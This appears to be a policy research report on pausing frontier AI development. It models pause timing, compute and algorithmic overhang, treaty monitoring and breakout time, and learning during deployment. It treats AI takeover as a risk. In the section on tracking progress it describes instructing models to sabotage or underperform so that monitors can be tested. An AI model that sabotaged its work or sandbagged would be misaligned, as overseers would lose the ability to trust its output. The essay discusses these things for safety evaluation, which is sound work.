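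Gan then supposes that a regulator promises to cap monthly hazard and to delay any stage of development by no more than 12 months, which represents the time a rival would need to catch up. The regulator must make both promises before anyone knows how productive safety research is.

His central example asks whether both promises are possible:

1. Without safety knowledge, the final model has a state hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe within a month is about 94 percent.
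2. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, so research must reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57. That takes about 5.8 halvings, since $2^{5.8} \approx 57$.
3. At the fitted productivity and with all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The company has at most 30 months, made up of the normal 18 and the permitted delay of 12. If research were less than $17.2/30 \approx 0.57$ times as productive as the fitted value, it could not produce enough knowledge in time.

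Below 0.57, no pause, slowdown or change in the order of research makes it possible to keep both promises. Above 0.57, keeping both may still be impossible, because the calculation doesn't include the compute needed to build the final model.

Gan therefore proposes a plan called "learn then replay". For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. By then the company has more compute, so capability research needs only an eighth of it and safety research gets the rest. Customers get nothing until month 30. Under this plan, the company can keep both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value.

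With productivity at exactly 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. At the fitted productivity, the chance is 2 percent under the plan, compared with the 75 percent Gan calculates at full speed. Under the plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value of their AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

### What if early knowledge fades?

Learn then replay assumes that knowledge gained from the first model fully protects against the last. If half of that knowledge becomes useless by the last model, productivity must be above the fitted value for both of the plan's promises to hold.

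Gan also tests when a single 12-month pause would lower the total risk most. During this pause, the company moves the compute it uses for capabilities to safety research, and afterwards it returns to its original path. He varies how much knowledge survives and whether stronger models make safety research more productive. The table shows the chance of catastrophe, which is 75 percent without a pause.

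| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then it lowers the risk by only three percentage points. In the table, fading knowledge roughly doubles the remaining risk, so it matters far more than the choice of date.

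The AI Futures Project, which prefers a late pause, may understate two drawbacks of starting late. The company has already been through part of the danger by then, and the model it holds during the pause is more hazardous than an earlier one would be. In Gan's basic scenario, waiting another month with the usual share of safety research increases the total risk after month 15.9 of the 18.

These results are weaker support for an immediate pause than they may seem. Month 0 in Gan's model is when AI can already automate all software engineering, so he does not test a pause at 2026 capability levels. He also assumes safety research is reasonably productive from the start. Someone who thinks early work achieves almost nothing until the final system exists would expect far more than a tripling.

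### How much the numbers can bear

Gan's scenario relies on figures that the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example" while saying it was highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment. The project supposed that full-speed development would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent risk of AI takeover, and that a good system of risk assessment could reduce that risk to around 40 percent. The number of companies and the time a rival needs to catch up come from the same source.

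Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent. He treats this fall as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share and no growth in compute during the pause. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018, so a year of research must reduce the later hazard to about 0.36 times its original level, or by 8.3 percent a month.

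The conclusion depends on the AI Futures Project's guess of 40 percent for the reduced risk. If the guess were 60 percent, the same method would imply that research removes only about 3.6 percent of later hazard a month. Meeting the same ceiling would then take more than 30 months even if all compute went to safety research, so no rule could satisfy both commitments.

Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Chen and colleagues measured improvement on benchmarks, but nobody knows how much a smaller gap on a deception test lowers the chance of catastrophe. The most dependable part of Gan's work is the structure of the argument. A regulator can deliver both low risk and a short delay only if researchers learn at some minimum rate, and a regulator who cannot show that they do has no basis for promising both.

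### How to tell whether understanding is catching up

During a pause, researchers could gather at least some evidence about that rate by testing how well safety knowledge carries over between existing models of different sizes and generations. They could develop a method on weaker models, then try it unchanged on stronger ones. Chen and colleagues did this across a fivefold difference in size, but a better test would also include changes in architecture, such as the move to looped Transformers. If the benefit shrank steadily with each step, researchers could roughly estimate how much would remain after the restart.

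Predicting a model's failures is a harder test of safety research than fixing them. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to forecast the failures of one generation of models from what people knew about the previous one. Researchers can test this on past models by hiding the later results and checking the forecasts against them. If researchers repeatedly failed to predict the problems of existing models, they would have little reason to be confident about the next one.

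Monitors need testing against models that try to defeat them. OpenAI's tests for Astra offer a starting point, as researchers can instruct a model to sabotage its work or underperform and count how often monitors catch it. If the model stays the same, a rising detection rate would reflect better monitoring. When companies release a new model every few months, it's much harder to separate progress in safety from changes in the models. Researchers could check automated safety research in a similar way, by planting known errors and recording how many the reviewers find. This would address Bowkis and colleagues' worry about convincing mistakes, at least for the kinds of error people think to plant.

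Counting failures in tests cannot rule out rare ones. If a model completed 54,000 independent test tasks without a serious failure, researchers could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate on such tasks was below about 1 in 18,000. A model that performed a million similar tasks a day could still fail more than 50 times a day. The result would be even less reassuring if the model recognised the tests. Researchers therefore also need to know why a model behaves well, which interpretability research aims to explain.

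The same measurements could help determine how long to stay at one level of capability. If forecasts, transfer and detection kept improving while the models stayed the same, more time at that level would still improve safety. If they levelled off, researchers would have to judge whether they had solved the problems within reach or had run out of ways to find the rest with those models.

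## Growing computing power and rival programmes

Researchers can keep a model unchanged for years while they study it, but the chips and methods for building its successor will keep improving unless someone restricts them too. Those improvements can make development faster after a restart than it was before the pause, and can help a rival who secretly breaks the pause.

### How an overhang builds up

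An overhang develops in four steps:

1. Developers stop training more capable models.
2. Factories keep making chips, companies keep building data centres, and researchers keep finding better methods.
3. The gap widens between the models that exist and the models that developers could build.
4. When the pause ends, developers can close the gap quickly because the chips and methods are already there.

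Progress in the years after the restart is therefore faster than it would have been without a pause, but developers do not end up further ahead than they would have been.

The size of the overhang depends on how fast compute grows. In Gan's economic model, it doubles every six months, roughly the rate at which the compute used for training has grown since the early 2010s. At that rate, four times as much compute would be available after a one-year pause, and 1,024 times as much after a five-year pause. Nora Belrose, in a version of the argument that PauseAI quotes, considers only how much computing power a given sum of money buys. That amount doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, the same sum would buy four times as much computing power after five years, 16 times as much after ten and 256 times as much after twenty.

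The two rates differ so much because developers have also been buying more chips and running them for longer. A five-year pause would produce a thousandfold overhang only if investors kept paying for new data centres at the same pace.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, also uses "hardware overhang" for a related problem. If there are already enough chips to run many powerful systems when somebody develops the first one, many may soon be running. A long pause could make this more likely, since data centres built to serve customers could run copies of any system that developers trained after the restart.

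### Better methods under a training cap

Better methods would add to the overhang even if a treaty capped training compute. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year, which would compound to $3^5 = 243$ times over five years.

Estimates of the yearly rate differ, and small differences compound. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses Meta's LLaMA models to measure how much capability improves with more compute, and attributes the remaining progress to better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer designs at different scales. The table shows what each rate would mean for a developer under a fixed cap.

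| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 243 times |
| Carlsmith (compute needed halves every eight months) | 2.8 times | 181 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, from LLaMA 2 | 4 times | 1,024 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, from the first LLaMA models | 5 or 8 times | 3,125 or 32,768 times |
| An earlier estimate cited in *On the Origin* (22,000 times in ten years) | 2.7 times | 148 times |
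| *On the Origin*, for very small training runs (20 times in ten years) | 1.35 times | 4.5 times |

The uncertainty within a single estimate can be as large as the differences between estimates. For LLaMA 2, one of the two measures in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 to 10 times a year. Compounded over five years, that range runs from no gain to a 100,000-fold gain.

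The low figure for small runs comes from experiments at around $10^{16}$ FLOP, a hundred million times below the limit in the draft treaty, so it does not predict progress under that limit. But it suggests that rates measured at the frontier may overstate progress for developers limited to small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the measured gains at 2023 scale, counted in logarithms, to the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

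Progress under a cap could therefore be less than 243-fold in five years, but it could also be harder to predict. Researchers who can train only small models might not notice that a new design works much better in large ones. Developers would then discover this only after the restart, when a great deal of compute would already be available.

### Which proposals restrict chips and research

Proposals for a pause treat these two sources of overhang very differently.

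| Proposal | Chips | Research on better methods |
|---|---|---|
| The open letter of 2023 | Not covered | Not covered in general |
| PauseAI | Would pause relevant improvements | Would pause relevant improvements |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Production continues and governments track the chips, but research on better chips is restricted | Restricted |
| Plan A | Compute keeps growing | Governments try to hold it back |
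| Plan A* | Supply heavily restricted | Continues more slowly |

PauseAI's limits would cover models with more than $10^{12}$ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and any model that developers expect to surpass GPT-4. The last condition is meant to include small models that better methods have made dangerous. PauseAI admits that this condition would be difficult to apply, because developers can't easily predict a model's capabilities before training it. It also expects limits on methods to be harder to enforce than limits on hardware, which is easier to trace.

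### Whether an overhang makes a pause dangerous

A rapid restart could defeat much of the purpose of a pause. As AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains, safety researchers would have less time to work with each new generation of models, and society would have less time to adjust to each level of capability before the next arrived. If a war or the collapse of a treaty ended the pause, governments would probably use all the accumulated compute at once.

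Supporting technology could also accumulate during a pause, alongside compute and training methods. One reader commenting on the forum copy of that article, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, argued that companies would spend the pause developing specialised chips, simulated environments for testing AI, and standard software for controlling robots. Each removes something that normally slows down the use of a new model, and all of them would take effect together after the restart.

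Several arguments suggest the danger is smaller or avoidable. The simplest is that governments can restart development in stages. After a one-year pause, for example, Gan's "learn then replay" plan would let a company use an eighth of its compute for capability research, and a regulator could enforce that limit. After a five-year pause, if compute grew at the same rate, the share would be about 0.05 percent. A developer held to so small a share would have a strong reason to exceed it, so a longer pause requires a stricter rule when it ends.

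Another argument is that a pause would slow the growth of compute. AI developers are among the largest buyers of advanced chips. If they could not train new models, they would need fewer chips, and manufacturers would invest less in better ones. Critics reply that chips also run existing models for customers, and that demand for this use would keep growing during a pause. They add that the graphics-chip industry grew by selling to video game players long before AI laboratories became important customers. A pause that leaves existing AI in use therefore leaves a larger overhang than one that also restricts use.

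AI Impacts adds that investors may leave a field that governments have banned once, and that students and researchers may choose other careers. Venture capital could return quickly, but experienced people would take longer to replace. Such departures seem more plausible in an industry that depends on promises of future success than in one with paying customers, which AI companies would still have during a pause.

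### Overhang in other technologies

To find out how common overhang is, AI Impacts examined several hundred graphs of technological progress. Most came from a database of 135 technologies and from 21 case studies of sudden advances. It looked for cases where an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, halted steady progress, which then rapidly returned to the old trend because an important input had continued to improve.

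The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 when war diverted industry to other work. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Few people put much money into the record, so people working on a more important technology might have adopted the jet engine sooner and more smoothly.

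Other cases were less like an AI pause. Optical cables and particle accelerators both improved rapidly after halts, but technical difficulties caused those halts. During Prohibition in the United States, legal production of alcohol stopped while industrial methods improved. AI Impacts found no reliable figures for the cost of producing alcohol before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol suddenly became much cheaper.

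The forum discussion produced another possible example of overhang, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships until 1936. By one reader's count, which gave small carriers less weight, the American navy went from the equivalent of 7 large aircraft carriers to 61 during the Second World War. Aircraft had improved a great deal while navies were building few ships. Another reader objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. A reply that followed up the suggestion in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found signs of overhang in the American and perhaps the Italian navy, but not in those of the other great powers. The figures were too unreliable to settle the matter.

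AI Impacts concludes that a pause in AI could create an overhang, but that people should not treat this as the most likely result. The search gives only modest support for that conclusion, because very few of these technologies had gone through a ban that governments later lifted completely, and few had an input that grew as fast as AI compute. AI Impacts suggests that overhang is rare partly because governments tend to extend bans or replace them with permanent rules. This makes a sudden jump seem less likely, but it also supports the fear that a pause would never end.

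### When a faster restart lowers the risk

An overhang does not necessarily make AI development more dangerous in total. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a pause in which nobody learns anything about safety. The existing system remains a hazard for longer, but compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company developing the system then moves through the later, more dangerous stages more quickly.

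In the 18-month scenario, growing compute alone doubles research speed each year. Gan measures how much research the growing compute has made possible by month $t$ as $2^{t/12} - 1$. Completing development takes $2^{18/12} - 1 \approx 1.83$ of this quantity. A company that pauses for the first 12 months starts with twice the research speed, and finishes when

$$2^{t/12} - 2 = 1.83,$$

which is after 23.2 months. The remaining work takes about 11 months instead of 18, so a year's pause delays the end by only five months.

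Waiting at the start adds 0.028 of cumulative hazard, because the early model is not very dangerous. Moving faster afterwards subtracts 0.201, because the company spends less time with each of the more dangerous models. The net reduction of 0.173 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 70 percent, even though nobody has learned anything.

A later pause keeps the company on a more dangerous model, while the reduction in risk afterwards stays about the same. In this scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the total risk if it starts before month 12.8 and raises it if it starts later.

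The result requires the monthly step hazard to rise only in proportion to speed. Moving twice as fast then doubles the hazard per month but halves the number of months, so the total does not change. If doubling the speed instead quadrupled the monthly step hazard, a 12-month pause at the start would increase the total risk. The company would afterwards be at least 35 percent faster at every stage, which would add at least 0.24 to the cumulative step hazard of 0.693, more than the pause had saved.

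The hazard might rise so steeply because safety tests take time, and a company that trains its next model before it finishes testing the last one may miss a failure that slower development would have revealed. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, but a regulator could avoid relying on an estimate by limiting research compute after the restart.

### How long a leader can wait

A country that pauses alone also has to consider how quickly its rivals will catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader through published work and other leaks. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

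When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and has to rely on its own slower research. If the follower's own research speed is $a$, the gap is $G$, and diffusion closes a fraction $\delta$ of the gap each month, the catch-up time is

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right).$$

This formula leaves out the growth of compute, which Gan adds in the full model. In that model, a six-month lead lets the leader pause for 12 months before the follower catches up. Better security that halved diffusion would add about three months. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would catch up in about six months.

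Domestic rules can backfire while a rival is racing. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But when the follower is included, the same ceiling raises the overall chance of a catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows down late, when its models are most capable, and the follower catches up with equally dangerous systems and weaker safety research.

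If both countries pause for 24 months and keep doing safety research, the chance falls to 7 percent. That figure assumes the first country to finish development can end the danger from the other's programme. If it can't, the chance is 79 percent, because the second country still goes through the same dangerous stages with less safety knowledge.

### Why an agreement becomes harder to keep

A joint pause keeps the gap between the two countries fixed, but the follower's catch-up time shrinks because compute keeps growing. After two years of full compliance, it has fallen from 12 months to 5.74. A breakout, in which one party resumes development, secretly or openly, while the other is still pausing, therefore moves faster in the second year than in the first. This shortens the response window, the time the other party has to act before it loses its position.

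Gan then asks when each country would still find it worthwhile to comply and to pay for inspections. He assigns values to four outcomes:

- Both countries keep the pause: 2.5 each.
- One breaks out without an effective response: 3.2 for that country.
- Both race: 1.0 each.
- One waits while the other advances: 0.6 for the country that waits.

A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is, because being caught leads to a race. If the chance of being caught is $q$, the expected value of cheating is $3.2(1-q) + 1.0q$, which is no better than the 2.5 from cooperation when $q$ is at least 32 percent. As the response window shrinks, inspectors have less time to find a breakout, so the countries must pay for more monitoring to keep the same chance of detection.

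Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. In the example, spending that much deters cheating only while the response window is at least 6.89 months.

| Months since the pause began | Catch-up time in months | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs (racing = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
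| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being supportable at month 18.9 because monitoring, though still technically possible, would then cost the two countries more than the agreement is worth to them. This happens even though neither has cheated and the visible gap is the same as on the first day. The agreement is far from secure even before then. A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

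Negotiators could make the agreement last longer by requiring both countries to do equal amounts of safety research. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the risk left after a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, the same reduction makes cooperation more valuable, so countries will pay for more monitoring and have less to gain from cheating. The agreement then remains supportable until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, by which time a breakout could no longer succeed before the planned restart at month 36. However, if the leader needs two months to resume development after discovering a breakout, the limit falls to month 10.9.

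Agreements between closely matched rivals are even harder to sustain. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. At the assumed monitoring cost, the countries could not sustain an agreement even at the start.

### A five-year pause

Plan A's formal pause lasts five years, much longer than any of these limits. If Gan's equations are extended over that period, the follower's catch-up time would be only about one month by the end. If monitoring cost half as much as assumed, an agreement planned for 60 months could be sustained only until about month 37.

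The comparison is loose, because Gan's countries pause earlier, when AI can automate software engineering. Plan A's public research would make compliance easier to check, but it would also bring the two countries closer to equality, which shortens the response window. Gan tested a slower scenario in which full-speed development takes 36 months and the planned pause lasts 72 months. The agreement stopped being supportable at month 19.1, or at month 27.8 with matched safety research, so planning a longer pause did not by itself enable the countries to keep it.

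These dates are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan himself chose the four values and the cost of monitoring, and he says there is no evidence to guide some of the inputs. When he replaced the assumed risks with those from his own simulation, the agreement was supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing was so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart could not deter anyone.

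In the game, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a decisive loss. But in the simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the final stage of development first. The dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military or political advantage.

The general mechanism is more dependable than the dates because it requires only that compute keeps growing and that monitoring costs something. In the model, the catch-up time would stop shrinking if the agreement froze the supply of compute, so restricting chips would reduce both the overhang at the restart and the advantage of cheating before it.

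### Setting the limit by breakout time

A proposal written shortly before the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would set the limit so that it leaves time to respond. It is modelled on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Governments would estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted AI to a gravely dangerous system. They would then set the limit so that this breakout time was at least two to three years.

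The proposal counts an AI as gravely dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. A system well short of that level might be harmless on its own but still too capable to permit, because AI helps build its successors. Going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to that level could take much less time than going from 60 to 80 percent.

Governments could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by allowing each organisation fewer chips. Gan's model illustrates the trade-off between the two when a follower cannot copy the leader. For a pause to begin with a response window of 6.89 months, a follower with as much compute as the leader must be 11.6 months behind. A follower with half the leader's compute need be only 7.3 months behind, and one with a quarter only 4.9 months.

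The limit would also have to change over time. The proposal would ban research on more efficient methods but assumes that some of these methods would leak anyway. If a leaked method made development faster, the authority in charge could lower the permitted level and order companies to destroy their most capable models. If somebody released a forbidden model openly, the authority could reduce the number of chips each organisation may hold.

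Keeping the margin would require limits on chips. If compute kept doubling every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a breakout time of two years would fall below one year after 19 months of pausing, and a breakout time of three years would do so after 34 months.

AI chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear material, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It produces about 60 of these machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. But a large stock of chips already exists, and chips can help develop better AI, whereas uranium does not help anyone enrich more uranium.

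The proposal would probably require governments to roll AI capabilities back from the September 2026 frontier. Its author thinks that AI able to improve itself is only one to two years away at the current pace, and would therefore have at least the most capable OpenAI and Anthropic models destroyed. Peter Barnett's argument about copies implies that a rival could not be sure a company had destroyed every copy. Governments also could not roll capabilities back below the level of the best openly released models, which the author estimates are only six to eight months behind the frontier. If those models were already too capable, governments could restore the margin only by reducing the number of chips.

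Inspectors in Iran could estimate breakout time from the number of centrifuges and the amount of enriched uranium. AI inspectors would have to forecast how quickly a secret team could make new discoveries. One proposal is to aim for an estimated margin of two to three years, in the hope that the true margin will be at least a year.

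## What a period of deployment would change

If a pause leaves existing AI in use, it begins a period of deployment in which people and companies keep adopting current systems while developers stop or slow scaling. A restart would then take place in an economy that AI had already changed. Some of those changes would help a government manage the restart carefully, and others would make that harder.

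### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

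*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today everybody knows about these effects, but change is difficult because so many things depend on cars. The legal study *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects of a technology become evident only as people build it into products, use it widely and organise their lives around it, and that this same process makes the technology hard to change.

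A pause would ease one half of the dilemma, because researchers could study the harms of existing AI without a new model making their findings out of date every few months. The other half would keep getting worse as businesses and public services continued to reorganise themselves around the systems they have.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it before it does much damage. He also recommended keeping several technical options available and building many small units instead of a few huge ones.

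Croy objects that this flexibility is expensive. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring a kind of pollution that nobody expected, so nobody could have known how much to spend on flexibility. He concludes that Collingridge's advice requires at least some ability to predict. Croy would keep some of the options under development easy to correct, and would spend more on flexibility where people can already foresee a serious danger. Loss of control over AI is such a danger, since many researchers think it would be severe even though they disagree about how likely it is.

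### What would be different at the restart

Several years of use would provide much better evidence about harm. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that laboratory tests can reveal a system's direct effects but may miss what happens when people adapt to it. For example, generative AI might discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, and later help them through personal tuition. Schools can find out which effect is larger only by using it. This evidence would make a careful restart easier, but it would all come from systems weaker than those developers wanted to build next.

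Economic dependence is growing quickly. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to the filing for its planned stock-market listing described in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* reports that more than 1,900 customers had each paid at least $1 million over the previous year, nearly twice as many as in April, and that about 250 had paid at least $10 million. These figures cover only one company's sales and don't measure how many customers could easily manage without it.

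Dependence on existing models does not by itself create pressure for a restart, because a hospital that relies on a 2026 model can keep using it as long as the pause allows existing systems to operate. Dependence becomes a problem after the restart, if customers have moved to a new model that a government then decides to withdraw.

AI companies and their suppliers have a much more direct interest in moving fast. Anthropic has committed to buying at least $269 billion of computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than eight years of revenue at the rate of sales in the first half of 2026. The company could meet these commitments if its sales kept growing, but during a pause all the growth would have to come from wider use of existing models. The three suppliers also resell those models, so they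 would gain from a restart through sales of both computing power and models.

Of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss for the half-year, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on notes that had risen in value, so the loss is a poor guide to whether the company could survive a pause. Its planned listing is more informative. Asianet Newsable cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company could be worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and investors paying that price would presumably expect years of further growth. After a listing, many more investors would lose money if a restart came late. Workers would be more divided, with those who expect AI to replace them wanting a slow restart or none, and those whose businesses depend on better AI wanting a fast one.

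The spread of openly released models would make a careful restart harder. By one estimate from September 2026, the best of these models were six to eight months behind the frontier. If their developers were allowed to catch up with the paused frontier but not to pass it, then within a year or so anybody could download a model about as good as the best one at the start of the pause. A government could no longer manage the restart by supervising a few companies, since many more developers would have a strong model to build on. Customers could also get for free more of what the leading companies sell, which would give those companies another reason to press for an early restart.

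Chips are spreading as well. Barnett notes that a few large data centres, mainly in the United States, hold most of the world's AI computing power, but that the number of chips in smaller countries is rising rapidly. For someone who wants to train a model in secret, the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total.

Public opinion could move either way. Barnett expects some people to support further development because AI helps them at work or keeps them company, and others to oppose it because they have lost jobs or seen criminals misuse it. So far, worry has grown as use has spread. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025. Public worry makes a reckless restart less likely, but it could also prevent a careful one, much as German voters stayed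 hostile to nuclear power after a fairly reassuring safety review.

Power may also shift from governments to companies. Barnett fears that AI companies will use their systems to win over the public, and cites a case in which a company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. At Anthropic, a company owned by the seven founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes after the listing, although a separate trust elects most of the board. Founders with that much control could accept a slow restart that other shareholders opposed, or resist a slow restart that a government wanted.

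Barnett thinks an agreement among states would be harder to reach if AI development spread to more countries, or if fewer countries aligned themselves with the United States or China. A war between those two would end even basic talks.

### Adopting a technology while learning about its harms

Economists have modelled how quickly a society should adopt a promising technology when it does not yet know how harmful the technology will be. Their models concern use, not training, so they apply to the period of deployment and to the release of new systems after a restart.

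*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that will one day cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors can return to the old technology and others are stuck with the new one. The damage in each sector is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

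The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it seems that the flaw exists. Suppose the initial probability is 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After $t$ quiet years, the probability has fallen to

$$\frac{0.2\,e^{-0.05t}}{0.2\,e^{-0.05t} + 0.8},$$

which is 13 percent after ten years and 8 percent after twenty. A sector should switch once its immediate gain from the new technology is larger than the expected loss from being stuck with it.

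Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example in which half of the sectors would be unable to switch back. The damage in a sector ranges from one to five times its output, and the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. Solving their equations for the earlier stages as well gives these dates:

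| Stage of adoption | New technology improves 0.6 points faster | 1.8 points faster |
|---|---|---|
| First sector switches | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half have switched | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All have switched | Year 43 | Year 59 |

In sectors where a new technology's damage would exceed its benefits, adoption should start earlier but finish later if the technology improves faster. An early start makes sense because the technology is soon much better than the old one. But its damage grows as quickly as its abilities, so being stuck with it becomes worse over time, which is a reason to finish later. Also, when the eventual gains are enormous, a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, a faster-improving technology should spread faster.

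Companies adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, companies take account of the square root of the damage they might cause. Under the same equations, full adoption then comes in about year 30 in the slower case and year 40 in the faster one.

Existing AI has spread far faster than in any of these paths, so the model is too late to guide its first use. It is still useful for deciding which uses should come first. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage may adopt freely while the most dangerous uses wait until the technology has a longer safety record. After a restart, a government could treat each new generation of AI this way.

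Gans disputes one of their assumptions. In their model, society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, which he calls "lab learning". He examines the opposite case, in which people discover harms only through use. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first of two periods equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Policymakers can then respond in the second period.

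To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology does damage of 4, and the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm was below 25 percent.

- If people can reverse adoption, they should adopt fully as long as the chance of harm is below about 39 percent. They accept a likely loss in the first period in exchange for finding out. (A sign error in the 2024 manuscript would put this limit at 61 percent, but its own payoffs give 39.)
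- If adoption is permanent and the chance of harm is 20 percent, they should adopt in about 69 percent of the economy and wait for results. Without learning they would have adopted everywhere.
- If adoption is permanent and the chance of harm is 28 percent, they should adopt in about 42 percent. Without learning they would not have adopted at all.
- If adoption is permanent and the chance of harm is above about 29 percent, they should not adopt.

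The chance to learn from use makes optimists more careful and encourages some pessimists to try the technology. Gans concludes that the case for delay depends on whether regulators can learn about harms without deployment. He notes that spending on ways to limit harms, such as better cyber-security, reduces the need to learn about harms first.

His argument is strongest for the harms he has in mind, such as misinformation and lost jobs, which grow with the number of people who use a system. In his model, adoption in 1 percent of the economy does at most 1 percent of the damage. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a single copy of a sufficiently dangerous system might cause a catastrophe. A period of deployment is therefore a good way to learn about the social effects of existing AI, but the chance to learn more is a poor reason to release a new system early.

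Regulators can combine both kinds of learning. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release a system immediately or must test it in a sandbox, and then use the test results to approve or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on harm because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot observe what each developer expects. A developer that was sure its system was harmless would ignore a tax it never expected to pay.

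### How governments could lose the option to pause again

If a restart went badly, a government might want to stop development a second time. Barnett's *The Closing Window* examines what could prevent a second stop. He assumes governments would use much the same measures as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, such as foreign inspections and limits on training compute. Most of these measures would also be necessary to slow or steer AI development, so a government that lost the ability to stop it would probably lose milder options too.

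He defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly, as one that could cause a catastrophe directly, could substantially help to develop such a model, or could be modified to do either. His judgement that existing models fall outside this definition will need regular review, because Chen and colleagues have already had Claude design and test training methods, though only on small models.

Several of his fifteen developments would weaken the practical means of control. Governments could lose track of existing chips, chip production could spread beyond a few factories, or owners could find ways to deceive the monitors. Developers could learn to train across many small sites, and restrictions on research could fail. States could also be unwilling to enforce the rules.

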